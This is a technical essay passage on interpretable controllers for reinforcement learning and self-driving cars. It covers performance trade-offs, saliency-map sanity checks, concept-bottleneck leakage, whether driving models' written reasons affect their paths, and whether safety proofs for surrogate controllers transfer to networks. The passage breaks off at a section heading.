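Engineers can test, monitor and verify a readable controller just as well as an opaque one, so there would be little reason to accept the opaque one if the two drove equally well. DARPA, the US military's research agency, expected performance and explainability to conflict in its effort to create AI systems whose decisions users can understand and appropriately trust. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes this conflict as an "inherent tension". The most accurate methods, such as deep learning, were often the least explainable, while decision trees were the most explainable and the least accurate.

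They illustrated this with a graph they called notional, and Gunning's slides for the programme also label the explainability axis "notional". The graph shows what the programme's founders expected and is not based on measurements.

Cynthia Rudin denies that there is a general trade-off between interpretability and performance. In 2022, she and two colleagues showed that a small oblique decision tree can always solve a certain kind of maze optimally. Each branch of an oblique tree tests a weighted sum of several inputs instead of a single input. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) objects that calling a controller a tree doesn't show that people can read it, so it measures interpretability as well as performance.

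### Four kinds of controller on 16 tasks

Kohler and colleagues distilled existing networks trained with reinforcement learning into four kinds of controller: linear formulas, decision trees, oblique trees and small neural networks. Counting different sizes separately, there were 15 types. They produced about 40,000 controllers, mostly with DAgger and related methods, for 16 tasks comprising eight classic control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari games.

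It then translated the best controllers into plain Python code without loops or hidden operations, and measured two things on the same type of processor:

- The time needed to compute one action stands in for the effort of working through a single decision by hand.
- The size of the program in bytes stands in for the effort of reading all of it.

One example program controls Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The program computes three weighted sums of position and velocity, one per action, and picks the action with the highest sum. At position −0.5 and velocity 0.02, the sums are −0.53 for "push left", −0.08 for "don't push" and 0.60 for "push right". If the velocity is −0.02 instead, "push left" has the highest sum, 0.71. The program pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, which a reader can check with a pocket calculator.

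On the classic control problems, the distilled controllers almost always matched the original networks. On the robots and Atari games, they fell short on average, although some individual controllers succeeded:

| Task | Numbers describing the state | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 8 | Simplifying the controller cost no reward up to a point, and a small network gave the best trade-off |
| Half Cheetah (a running robot) | 17 | Some relatively interpretable controllers solved the task |
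| Pong | 20 | A tree gave the best trade-off, and the most complex controllers failed |
| Seaquest | 180 | No distilled controller solved the game |

No type of controller was best on every task. Which type was easier to read depended on which of the two measures was used. Trees needed less time per decision than networks, but a network could be shorter to read in full.

The Seaquest result is weak evidence for a trade-off because the small networks failed too, so the cause could be the size limit or the imitation method. The team trained only about 400 controllers across all four Atari games, compared with 35,000 for classic control. It gave the Atari controllers object positions directly, so the results don't show whether a readable controller could work from the screen image. Neither measure involved human readers.

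### Programs and networks in unfamiliar situations

Advocates of programs also claim that they cope better with new situations. In the racing tests described earlier, the programs of Verma and colleagues had this advantage over networks until Rajabpour and colleagues rewarded the networks less for speed. The reward at each step was

βV cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|,

where V is the car's speed, θ is its angle to the track and d is its distance from the centre line. The team lowered β from 1 to 0.5. Suppose the car points 10° away from the track's direction and d is 0.35. With β at 1, each extra unit of speed adds 0.46 to the reward, so the network learns to go faster even when it is badly placed. With β at 0.5, each extra unit of speed costs 0.03, so slowing down pays.

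The lap times, in minutes and seconds, show how much speed this cost:

| Track | Program | Network, β = 1 | Network, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier training track | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| New track | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 |
| New track | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 |
| Harder training track | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| New track | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 |
| New track | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 |

The few cautious networks that learned the harder track were faster than the programs, both there and on the two new tracks that followed.

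In Karel, a grid world where an agent moves around and picks up markers, Rajabpour and colleagues changed the inputs instead. Earlier networks took the whole grid as input and failed when it grew to 100 × 100 squares. The new networks took only the neighbouring squares, as the programs did, plus their own last action. They needed that action to distinguish going up a staircase from going down. On the large grid, these networks got perfect scores on four of five tasks, and the programs on two.

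The third test, leaving a tight parking space, was inconclusive. Two of 30 programs solved all 100 test cases and none of 15 networks did, but the average success rates were almost the same, at 16% and 18%.

Much of the programs' apparent advantage therefore came from driving slowly and using few inputs. Engineers can make a network do both without making it readable. Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to do better where a task needs an organised memory. In a large maze with few walls, a program found by an AI-guided search solved every test, while networks solved about one in ten. However, the comparison is less even because the program could jump between distant squares as it searched.

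These studies give no general reason to expect a readable controller to perform worse when its input is a short list of meaningful quantities, up to about 20 in Kohler and colleagues' tests. Engineers still have to try several types of readable controller, because the best one depends on the task. It is still unknown whether readable controllers perform worse with hundreds of quantities.

### Readable rules on top of a learned estimate

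A camera-based car needs a network to estimate such a list. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a readable rule works with such an estimate. They adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, for a driving competition. Its network proposes a path and estimates the motion of the vehicle ahead. A short rule then sets the target speed to the lowest of the planned speed, the speed the next bend allows, and the speed the vehicle ahead allows.

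The team tested the system in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs real scenes and renders what the cameras would see as the car moves. The car caused front collisions in 15 of 433 scenes with the full rule, and in 76 without the limit for the vehicle ahead. The number stayed between 12 and 18 for every change to the network's training. The system's lead over its closest rival in these tests also came from the rule, since the two scored about the same without it.

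This is good evidence that a readable part can improve a controller. It doesn't rule out that a network could learn to brake just as well, because Gao and colleagues never trained theirs to slow down.

*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) puts readable scores inside the planner. Its method, CLAP-AD, replaces the last part of an existing model. It predicts a path, then scores each possible speed separately for collisions, traffic lights and stop signs. A simple rule chooses among the speeds whose scores all exceed a threshold.

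The training labels for the stop-sign score depend on the braking each speed would require, v²/(2d), where d is the distance to the stop line. The label is 1 if that braking is comfortable and falls to 0 at the limit. If the line is 18 m away, braking is comfortable up to 3 m/s² and the limit is 6 m/s², then a speed of 9 m/s requires 2.25 m/s² and is labelled 1. A speed of 12 m/s requires 4 m/s² and is labelled 0.67, and 15 m/s requires 6.25 m/s² and is labelled 0. If the car runs a stop sign, engineers can check whether this score was wrong.

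On Bench2Drive, a set of short routes in a driving simulator, CLAP-AD raised UniAD's driving score by 28.5 points out of 100 and VAD's by 32.7. It slightly lowered the score of TFv6, a stronger and more recent model. We can't attribute the gains to readability alone, because CLAP-AD also learns from safety labels instead of imitating the speed of a human or simulated expert.

Controllers that make readable decisions from learned estimates can thus perform well, and much of the remaining difficulty seems to lie in the estimates. On navhard, a difficult version of the NAVSIM benchmark, a rule-based planner given the true positions of all objects scored 56.6. The best camera-based planner tested in *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) scored 49.2.

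### Displayed stages on driving benchmarks

For end-to-end driving, the natural comparison is between models that display intermediate stages, such as detected vehicles and forecasts, and models that don't. Bench2Drive scores driving on 220 routes. Its driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.6 for a collision with a vehicle. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists scores of 45.81 for UniAD and 42.35 for VAD, both of which display their stages, and 89.15 for SparseDriveV2, the best planner in its collection.

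Models that output control commands directly also vary widely in score. *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 30.47 for one such model, 59.53 for another and 77.90 for its own. Adding CLAP-AD's gain to the UniAD score above would bring UniAD to about 74 with its displayed stages still in place, so the stages alone don't determine the score.

Other differences between the models could easily hide the effect of the stages:

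- Many older models learned from one simulated expert, while several recent ones learned from a stronger one, as *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) points out. The routes are also only about 150 m long, and some run through towns that the models saw in training.
- Scoring rules differ. Wang and colleagues found that one planner, Hydra-NeXt, scored 65.89 under one set of rules and 73.86 under another.
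- The image network matters. In *Object Concepts Emerge from Motion* (2026), changing only this part of a planner moved its NAVSIM score from 87.2 to 90.5.

NAVSIM's standard test, by contrast, is open-loop. On NAVSIM's first version, human drivers score 94.8 out of 100 according to *SUV* (2026), while Wang and colleagues list 83.4 for UniAD and 93.5 for DriveSuprim. They found that the NAVSIM and Bench2Drive rankings of eight planners mostly matched, but SafeDrive fell from third to fifth.

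Gao and colleagues removed one source of variation by running several published planners through the same test software. Higher is better in every column:

| Planner | Design | AlpaSim (0–1) | HUGSIM (0–1) | NAVSIM v2 (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | displayed stages | 0.119 | 0.327 | not given |
| AutoVLA | vision-language-action model | 0.185 | 0.280 | 89.2 |
| DrivoR | scores candidate paths | 0.349 | 0.322 | 90.1 |
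| WA-JEPA | predicts how the scene will develop | 0.331 | 0.461 | 91.7 |
| py123d_garage | TransFuser, trained in AlpaSim | 0.774 | 0.457 | 88.6 |
| Lao Siji | adapted openpilot, trained in AlpaSim | 0.907 | 0.460 | 88.7 |

UniAD comes last in AlpaSim, but in HUGSIM, another closed-loop simulator, it does about as well as DrivoR and better than AutoVLA. The two planners trained in AlpaSim lead there by a wide margin. Gao and colleagues caution that the other planners' AlpaSim scores reflect the unfamiliar simulator as much as the planners themselves.

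Zhang and colleagues came closest to isolating the stages. They trained the TransFuser planner with and without the extra task of detecting vehicles and mapping the road. It scored 83.6 on NAVSIM v2 with the task and 82.6 without it. When they also trained the planner to imitate the internal features of a large image model, the best scores were 89.3 with the task and 89.1 without it. Learning to produce a readable display did not lower the scores in these tests and may have raised them slightly.

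But TransFuser's planner doesn't have to use what the display shows, so the result doesn't measure how much a bottleneck reduces performance. That remains unknown for full end-to-end driving.

### An experiment on the cost of a bottleneck

A research team could measure it by training three versions of one planner:

1. The first learns only to drive.
2. The second also learns to display vehicles, lanes and forecasts, but its planner can use any internal feature.
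3. The third learns the same display from the same labels, and its planner receives only the displayed quantities.

All three versions would need the same image network, driving data, training objective for the path, amount of computation and, as nearly as possible, number of parameters. The team would then test them in closed loop, in towns that are not in the training data and among road users who react to the car. Comparing the first two versions would show the effect of the extra labels on performance, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the bottleneck.

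Each version would need several training runs. In Gao and colleagues' AlpaSim tests, two systems counted as different only if their scores differed by more than 0.034 on the 0–1 scale after one run each, or by more than 0.020 after three. The team should also repeat the experiment with a longer list of displayed quantities. If the third version drove worse only with the short list, the cause would be the missing information rather than the bottleneck itself.

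## Do explanations report what the network computes?

Even if a readable display costs nothing in performance, it can mislead the people who rely on it. Nobody can tell whether an explanation is faithful just by looking at it, so researchers change something and check whether the explanation and the action respond together. They can change:

- The weights. An explanation of what a network has learned should change when random numbers replace the trained weights.
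- The input. If a car brakes because of hazard lights, it should stop braking when researchers edit the lights out of the image, and the explanation should no longer cite them.
- The internal state, including any concepts or written reasons that the network passes on. If the value "pedestrian ahead" causes the braking, lowering it should stop the braking. When Motzkus and Bernhard switched off features inside a planner, they ran a test of this kind.

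### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran two tests on saliency methods for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redrew the saliency map after each layer. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess on new images, so if saliency maps show what a network has learned, its maps should differ from those of a properly trained network.

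Plain gradient maps changed in both tests, as did the maps from Grad-CAM, which marks the regions of the last convolutional layer that most affect the score for a class. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map whatever the weights were. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using a network. An engineer could therefore see a clear outline of an obstacle in the map even if the network had learned nothing.

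Methods that multiply the gradient by the input gave mixed results. Suppose three pixels have brightness 0, 0.9 and 0, and the trained network's gradients are 2, 3 and −1. The map's values are then 0, 2.7 and 0. If random weights change the gradients to −1, −2 and 4, the values become 0, −1.8 and 0. The middle value changes sign, but that pixel still stands out because the other two are black. Adebayo and colleagues saw this with a photograph of a bird, whose shape remained visible in the map after they randomised several blocks of layers.

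NVIDIA's VisualBackProp could not pass the early steps of the weight test, because its maps ignore PilotNet's last three layers.

Later researchers found that a method can fail the weight test and still be useful. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results depend on the task. In its test images, only one of several objects determined the correct label. Guided backpropagation passed on these images because it highlighted that object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a network with random weights.

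A method can also pass the weight test without being informative. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that maps made of random noise score well because each one is different. Guided backpropagation scored badly on the test, but it did better than several gradient methods when researchers covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output. Failing the weight test is therefore a reason to be suspicious of a method, but the test is a poor way to rank methods.

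*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a more direct measure, called infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared error when the map is used to predict how changes in the input will change the output. If a map gives the hazard lights an effect of 2 per unit of brightness, dimming them by 0.5 should lower the braking command by 1. If the command falls by only 0.2, the squared error is 0.64. The result depends on which changes the engineers try, since a map can be accurate for slight dimming and wrong about switching the lights off.

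Researchers still use the randomisation tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies them to networks that locate objects, which are closer to a car's perception system than classifiers are. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps from its interpretable image classifier changed substantially when its weights were randomised.

### Moving the tunnel

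A saliency map can depend on a network's weights without supporting the explanation people draw from it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims that 11 papers had made about game-playing networks from saliency maps. Forty of the claims proposed explanations for the network's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were untestable, such as the claim that a network had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

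Atrey and colleagues tested three such explanations on two Atari games, using versions that let them move objects or change the score directly. Blurring or masking pixels can produce an image that the game would never show, and the response to that image may be weak evidence of how the network behaves in normal play.

- In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The map highlighted a gap in the wall, which suggested that the network had learned to aim for gaps. If so, the highlighting should have followed the gap when the researchers moved the bricks sideways. Instead, its strength depended on where the gap was on the screen.
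- In Amidar, a maze game, the map highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player's own figure. The researchers froze the score, reset it, randomised it or made it count down. The network's play deteriorated by different amounts, while the highlighting followed nearly the same pattern as before.
- Enemies in Amidar seemed to stand out more in the map when they were close to the player. Moving them closer or further away had practically no effect on their saliency.

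Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but cannot confirm them. They studied one training method and two games, but the same problem arises in driving. A map that highlights a cyclist doesn't show that the network has learned to keep its distance from cyclists. In the "hint pixel" experiment by Greydanus and colleagues, the maps did reveal which networks relied on the hints. The two results are compatible because Greydanus and colleagues had added the pixels themselves and so knew what they meant.

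### Concepts that carry more than their names

A concept bottleneck network computes the action from the concept values it displays, but those values can leak information that the concepts' names do not mention. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) traces this leakage to the use of probabilities instead of plain yes-or-no values.

Suppose a car has only two concepts, the probability p that there is a pedestrian ahead and the probability q that there is a cyclist ahead. It brakes if p + q is at least 0.2. Joint training has produced these values:

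| Scene | p | q | Rounded to yes or no | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 0.04 | 0.02 | no, no | keep speed |
| Pedestrian | 0.95 | 0.02 | yes, no | brake |
| Cyclist | 0.04 | 0.96 | no, yes | brake |
| Stopped lorry | 0.04 | 0.22 | no, no | brake |

All four actions are correct, and so are all the concepts after rounding. But the rounded concepts are the same for the lorry and the clear road. The car can distinguish the two scenes only because q is slightly higher for lorries, a difference that has nothing to do with cyclists.

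An engineer who replays the lorry scene sees a 22% probability of a cyclist, knows that there was none and sets q to 0. The correction is accurate, but it lowers the sum to 0.04, so the car drives into the lorry.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where y is the output, c stands for the yes-or-no concepts and ĉ for the probabilities. H is the uncertainty about the output that remains once the concepts are known, measured here in bits. If the four scenes are equally common, "no, no" occurs half the time and leaves one bit of uncertainty, because braking and keeping speed are equally likely. The average is 0.5 bits. The probabilities remove all of it, so the leakage is 0.5 bits.

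*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) gives an example with handwritten digits. The concepts were "this is a 4" and "this is a 5", and the task was to tell odd digits from even ones in a dataset with no 4s or 5s. The concepts' probabilities helped to predict the answer, even though the concepts should have been useless for this task.

Rounding the values would stop the leak in the lorry example, but *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports that yes-or-no concepts can leak too. Ten of them can form 1,024 patterns, and training can give a pattern a meaning that none of the ten names suggests. Sun and colleagues reduced leakage significantly by changing the training so that the model can separate two classes only when their concepts differ. Under that rule, the car would have to treat the lorry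 like a clear road until the team added a concept such as "stopped vehicle".

Engineers can find leaks with a test from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025). They start with the concepts whose true labels are least related to the output and train two simple classifiers to predict the output, one from the model's values for those concepts and one from the true labels. If the first classifier does better, the values are leaking information about the output. The engineers then add the remaining concepts one at a time, repeat the comparison, and average the gaps between the two classifiers' performance.

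*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that some models let information bypass the concepts, and that forcing all of it through the bottleneck can make them much less accurate. In the example, only the leak prevents a collision. That is a good reason to keep a leak until the information it carries has been replaced, but it doesn't make the display more faithful to what the network computes.

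### Whose idea of similarity?

Prototype networks can mislead people in a different way. Norrenbrock and colleagues pointed out that people may interpret an explanation such as "this scene resembles that one" using their own idea of resemblance, which often fails to predict the network's similarity scores.

Suppose the encoder in PW-Net responds mainly to flashing lights, and the "brake" prototype is a picture of a broken-down car. A flashing roadworks sign might then get a similarity score of 3.9 and an unlit broken-down car only 0.2, though most people would consider the car more similar to the prototype. The scores are faithful because they produce the action, but the picture is misleading because it doesn't show which of its properties affect the score. Engineers can identify those properties by editing one at a time, for example by switching off the lights, and recomputing the score.

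### Rewriting a car's reasons

Written reasons are easier to test, because researchers can replace the text and leave everything else alone. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained several versions of a driving model on about 50,000 samples. Each version received different information, and the team tested it in closed loop among road users that did not react to the car:

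| Version of the model | Planning score over 3 seconds |
|---|---|
| Images, own motion and route, written reasons | 92.38 |
| The same, without written reasons | 92.60 |
| Own motion and route only | 92.54 |
| Images and written reasons only | 79.19 |

Song and colleagues then replaced the decision in the first version's written reason with an incompatible one from another scene. The score fell only from 92.38 to 92.17. In another test, they mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded motion. In every output they inspected, the reason still described the correct manoeuvre, but the path went the other way.

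The reasons did not produce this model's good scores. But a version that received no images did just as well, so the test can't have included many situations where the next three seconds depended on what was ahead. Reasons might matter more in harder scenes.

Manalu and colleagues edited the reasons of four published models, mostly on recordings of real driving events. The table gives the average distance by which each edit moved the planned path, after subtracting the effect of a harmless rephrasing. The last column shows the effect of blanking the cameras, for comparison:

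| Model | Reason deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 0.11 m | 2.58 m |
| ORION (different recordings) | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 0.02 m | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 0.07 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.005 m | 0.64 m | 0.48 m | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA and ORION needed some text in the usual place, but its meaning had little effect. Replacing the reason with meaningless characters changed their paths more than reversing the decision did. Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to meaning, but only weakly. The average shift of 0.64 m is far too small for a car that is stopping as the rewritten text instructed. A car travelling at 12 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² is 18 m further back after three seconds than one that keeps its speed.

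Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the unedited reasons described the path correctly. When AutoVLA's reason mentioned moving left or right, the path ended on that side in 66 of 74 scenes. For Alpamayo 1.5, it did so in 71 of 155, which is close to chance. The check uses only the side on which the path ends, so a small nudge to the left on a right-hand bend may count as a contradiction. Even so, the results for the two models show that how well a reason describes an action does not indicate whether it influences that action.

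The object-removal test gave more encouraging results. When the researchers erased the object that a model had cited, the model's new reason never described that object as still present. But the path did not always match the new reason. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's reason changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same.

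*CausalDriveBench* compared 13 models on questions about what would change a car's behaviour, such as a light turning red. The best answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered more questions correctly were no better at planning a path for the changed scene.

A stated reason can be a useful warning even if it doesn't control the path. *Lost in Fog* (2026) disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor input in eight ways across 1,996 clips. The path moved by 21.8 m on average where the reason changed, against 4.1 m where it didn't. The disturbance may have disrupted both separately, so this doesn't show that the reason influenced the path, but a monitor could still treat a sudden change of reason as a sign of trouble.

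### Braking because the brake light is on

A faithful explanation can reveal that the controller is wrong. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to brake from images that include the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the indicator is on, mistaking an effect of braking for a cause.

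Tests on recordings would hardly reveal the fault. Suppose a driver brakes ten times in a 1,000-frame recording, for 30 frames each time, and the indicator lags one frame behind the pedal. A network that copies the indicator is wrong only on the first frame of each braking and the first frame after it, so it makes 20 errors and is 98% accurate. On the road, the same network never brakes, because it brakes only when the indicator is on, and the indicator turns on only after the network brakes.

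de Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect by displaying the previous action on the screen in Atari games. In Pong, this made the network better at predicting the expert's moves in new recordings but worse at playing. They also cite an earlier experiment in a realistic driving game. A network that received the car's recent positions predicted the recorded driving better than one that did not, but it had about twice as many collisions (6.49 compared with 3.38). Song and colleagues' models may have the same fault, since they relied so heavily on the car's own motion.

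A faithful saliency map would highlight the indicator, and the team could then cover it and retrain. The network might still not learn the right cue, because it could pick up another trace of the driver's last action, such as the car already slowing down.

De Haan and colleagues propose to fix this by experiment. They train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then let it act with different subsets and keep the subset that earns the most reward. Because 14 inputs have 16,384 subsets, the method estimates the value of each input separately instead of trying every subset. On two simple control tasks, it found the right inputs within tens of trial runs. It needs inputs that each represent a separate factor, which camera pixels do not, and de Haan and colleagues had not tested it on realistic driving. *GABRIL* (2025) instead guides training with records of where human experts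 look, so that the network relies less on misleading cues.

### Training for faithful explanations

If researchers can measure faithfulness, they can also try to train for it. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, reward a driving model for reasons that hold together at every step. Another AI model checks five pairs:

- the scene and its description
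- the description and the justification
- the justification and the stated decision
- the decision and the path
- the justification and the path

This raised their faithfulness score by 18% compared with training on path error alone, and by 4% compared with a method that rewards only agreement between words and path. The trained model also responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading existing model to rare situations that the team had edited into images.

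Foutter and colleagues prove that a faithful model would pass all five checks, but acknowledge that an unfaithful one could pass them too. Their score therefore measures only consistency, since a model might compute its path directly from the images and produce a consistent explanation alongside.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found a similar gap in image classifiers. Training explanations to highlight evidence that people consider relevant made them more plausible, but did not reliably make them reflect the model's decisions more accurately. One training method reduced the classifier's dependence on misleading shortcuts but made its explanations less accurate. A team that uses such a method has to test the explanations again after training.

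Most tests of written reasons measured a single planned path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, calls for closed-loop tests of whether the reasoning affects driving. If an edit to the reasons moves one path by half a metre, the next plan might correct the shift, or the shifts might accumulate over successive plans.

Until such tests exist, developers can limit their claims to what they have tested. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating what the map highlights, what the network has supposedly learned about it and what behaviour should follow. For the hazard-light network, the claim might be that the map highlights the lights because the network has learned to detect flashing, so it should brake for a flashing roadworks sign but not for an unlit lorry. If engineers confirm this in 200 daytime scenes at up to 12 m/s, they have support for the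 claim in daylight at those speeds, but they would need new tests before applying it to driving at night.

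## Does a safety proof about the surrogate hold for the network?

Engineers can check a short decision tree or formula much more easily than a large network, so they might prove that a surrogate is safe and use that proof to argue that the network is safe too. Even if the two almost always choose the same action, the argument works only if the engineers can limit the effect of the remaining disagreements.

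### A collision at 99% fidelity

The braking rule fitted earlier was "if v > 10 and d < 15, brake", while the network brakes at 18 m when the speed is 12 m/s. If the rule controlled the vehicle at that speed, it would start to act at 15 m. The vehicle would cover 6 m during the half-second reaction time, which leaves 9 m for braking at 6 m/s². It would hit the obstacle at

√(12² − 2 × 6 × 9) = 6 m/s.

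At 12 m/s, the rule and the network disagree only when the gap is between 15 and 18 m. If the test states at that speed have gaps spread evenly from 0 to 300 m, the rule's fidelity is 99%. But every approach to an obstacle passes through the 15 to 18 m range, where the controller must start braking.

In this example, the network is safe but the surrogate is not. If the network braked at 15 m and the surrogate at 18 m, the fidelity would be the same. An assessor could prove that the surrogate always stops in time at 12 m/s, but the vehicle would still crash because the network controls it.

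### How far apart the two paths can get

To transfer a proof, engineers need a limit on how far the network's path can stray from the surrogate's. Three numbers determine it:

- ε is the largest difference between the two controllers' actions in the same state, over all the states that matter.
- K is the most that one unit of difference in the action can change the next state.
- L is the Lipschitz constant of the network's closed loop. If the network controls two identical vehicles that are a distance e apart, they will be at most Le apart one step later.

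Let eₜ be the distance between the two paths after t steps from the same starting state. During the next step, the existing distance can grow to at most Leₜ, and the difference between the actions can add at most Kε. Therefore

eₜ₊₁ ≤ Leₜ + Kε.

The distance is at most Kε after one step and Kε(1 + L) after two. After T steps it is at most

Kε(1 + L + … + L^(T−1)) = Kε(L^T − 1)/(L − 1).

If L is exactly 1, the limit is KεT. When Kε is 0.01 m and T is 100, the limit on the distance between the paths is about 26 m if L is 1.05, 1 m if L is 1, and less than 0.1 m if L is 0.9. If engineers have proved that the surrogate always stops at least 0.5 m short of an obstacle, then of these three values, only an L of 0.9 is small enough for them to conclude that the network never hits the obstacle within those 100 steps.

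When L is below 1, the closed loop is contracting, meaning it shrinks small deviations. *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations* (2025) cites similar limits for continuous-time systems, and stronger ones for contracting systems. Tools such as α,β-CROWN can help establish contraction, according to the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026).

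The calculation doesn't work for a controller that switches between no braking and full braking. Two vehicles a millimetre apart, on either side of the 18 m threshold, would receive opposite commands, so no finite L exists. Engineers have to compare the resulting motions directly instead, as in the collision calculation.

### Why a low average error is not enough

Sampling can't establish ε by itself, because ε must bound the difference between the controllers in every state. If engineers compare the controllers in 3,000 random states and never find a difference above ε, they can claim with 95% confidence that the difference exceeds ε in fewer than one state in 1,000. Those exceptions may still be the states that the vehicle passes through just before a collision.

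A small average error can also grow quickly in closed loop. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) study imitators trained only on recordings of an expert, without knowledge of how the system responds to commands. They prove that, for some systems, any smooth, deterministic imitator's error in operation exceeds its error on the recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even if the system is stable both with and without the expert controlling it.

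The proof uses two systems that are indistinguishable in the recordings but need different corrections. Any imitator that matches the recordings well will destabilise one of the two. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands eventually worked better than any learned imitator.

Engineers who distil a network can avoid this worst case because they can run the network on new states and may know the vehicle's dynamics. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that sufficiently varied recordings limit error growth.

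### Good averages, bad trajectories

*Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (Cyranka, Church and Lessard, 2023) tests how differently a network and its surrogates can behave in closed loop on two simulated tasks. In the first, a motor too weak to lift a pendulum directly has to swing it upright and hold it there. In the second, a cart moves back and forth to swing up a pole and balance it.

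For each task, the researchers trained a deep network with TD3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, then used symbolic regression to fit formulas to the network's actions in states recorded during training. The fitted pendulum formula performed poorly, with an average reward of −1,061 compared with −149 for the network. They therefore tuned the formula's constants to increase the reward directly, using either gradients or an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES. For comparison, they also distilled a small network for each task and tested a pendulum formula from earlier research.

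The team varied how the simulator calculates motion over each short time step. The explicit method moves the pendulum using its old velocity, while the semi-implicit method updates the velocity first. At a velocity of 1 and an acceleration of 2, a step of 0.05 seconds moves the pendulum by 0.05 with the explicit method and 0.055 with the semi-implicit method. Such a small change should hardly affect a robust controller.

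The table gives the average reward over 100 pendulum runs, where 0 is the maximum:

| Controller | Semi-implicit (used in training) | Explicit |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 | −138 |
| Small network, 10 neurons | −157 | −304 |
| Formula from earlier research | −150 | −703 |
| Formula tuned with CMA-ES | −165 | −659 |
| Formula tuned with gradients | −207 | −604 |

The formula from earlier research performed almost as well as the deep network in the training simulator, but with the explicit method, the formula's average reward was about five times worse than the network's.

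### Proving that a bad trajectory exists

Cyranka and colleagues suspected that the formulas had trajectories on which the pendulum never settles. They looked for these in three steps:

1. An evolutionary search finds starting states that lead to the largest total penalty.
2. Newton's method adjusts a promising trajectory until its last state leads almost exactly back to its first.
3. Interval arithmetic checks that a true repeating trajectory exists close to the approximate one.

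Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain the true value, so rounding errors can't invalidate the result. For example, multiplying [1.9, 2.1] by [2.9, 3.1] gives [5.51, 6.51].

The check uses one further correction of the approximate trajectory, similar to a step of Newton's method. It calculates an upper limit Y on the size of this correction and an upper limit Z on the factor by which the correction can multiply the distance between two nearby candidates. If Z is below 1 and holds for all candidates within Y/(1 − Z) of the approximation, repeated corrections converge to exactly one true repeating trajectory within that distance. With Y at 0.000001 and Z at 0.5, this distance is 0.000002.

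The team proved that the gradient-tuned formula has such trajectories even in the training simulator. In one, the pendulum keeps rotating and repeats its motion every 38 steps, or 1.9 seconds. Each step adds at least 0.18 points to the penalty, which therefore grows without limit. This is not apparent from the average reward of −207. The formula from earlier research and the one tuned with CMA-ES both have repeating trajectories with the explicit method. The search found no stable repeating trajectories for the deep network in the pendulum task.

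The worst 1,000-step run of a tuned formula in the training simulator scored −9,870, compared with −426 for the deep network. A pendulum that hangs motionless for 1,000 steps also scores −9,870, because it loses π² (about 9.87) points per step. Both tuned formulas output zero torque in that position, so the pendulum never starts to move. A tiny push would free it, so this fault is less serious than the endless rotation.

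### Mixed results with the cart and pole

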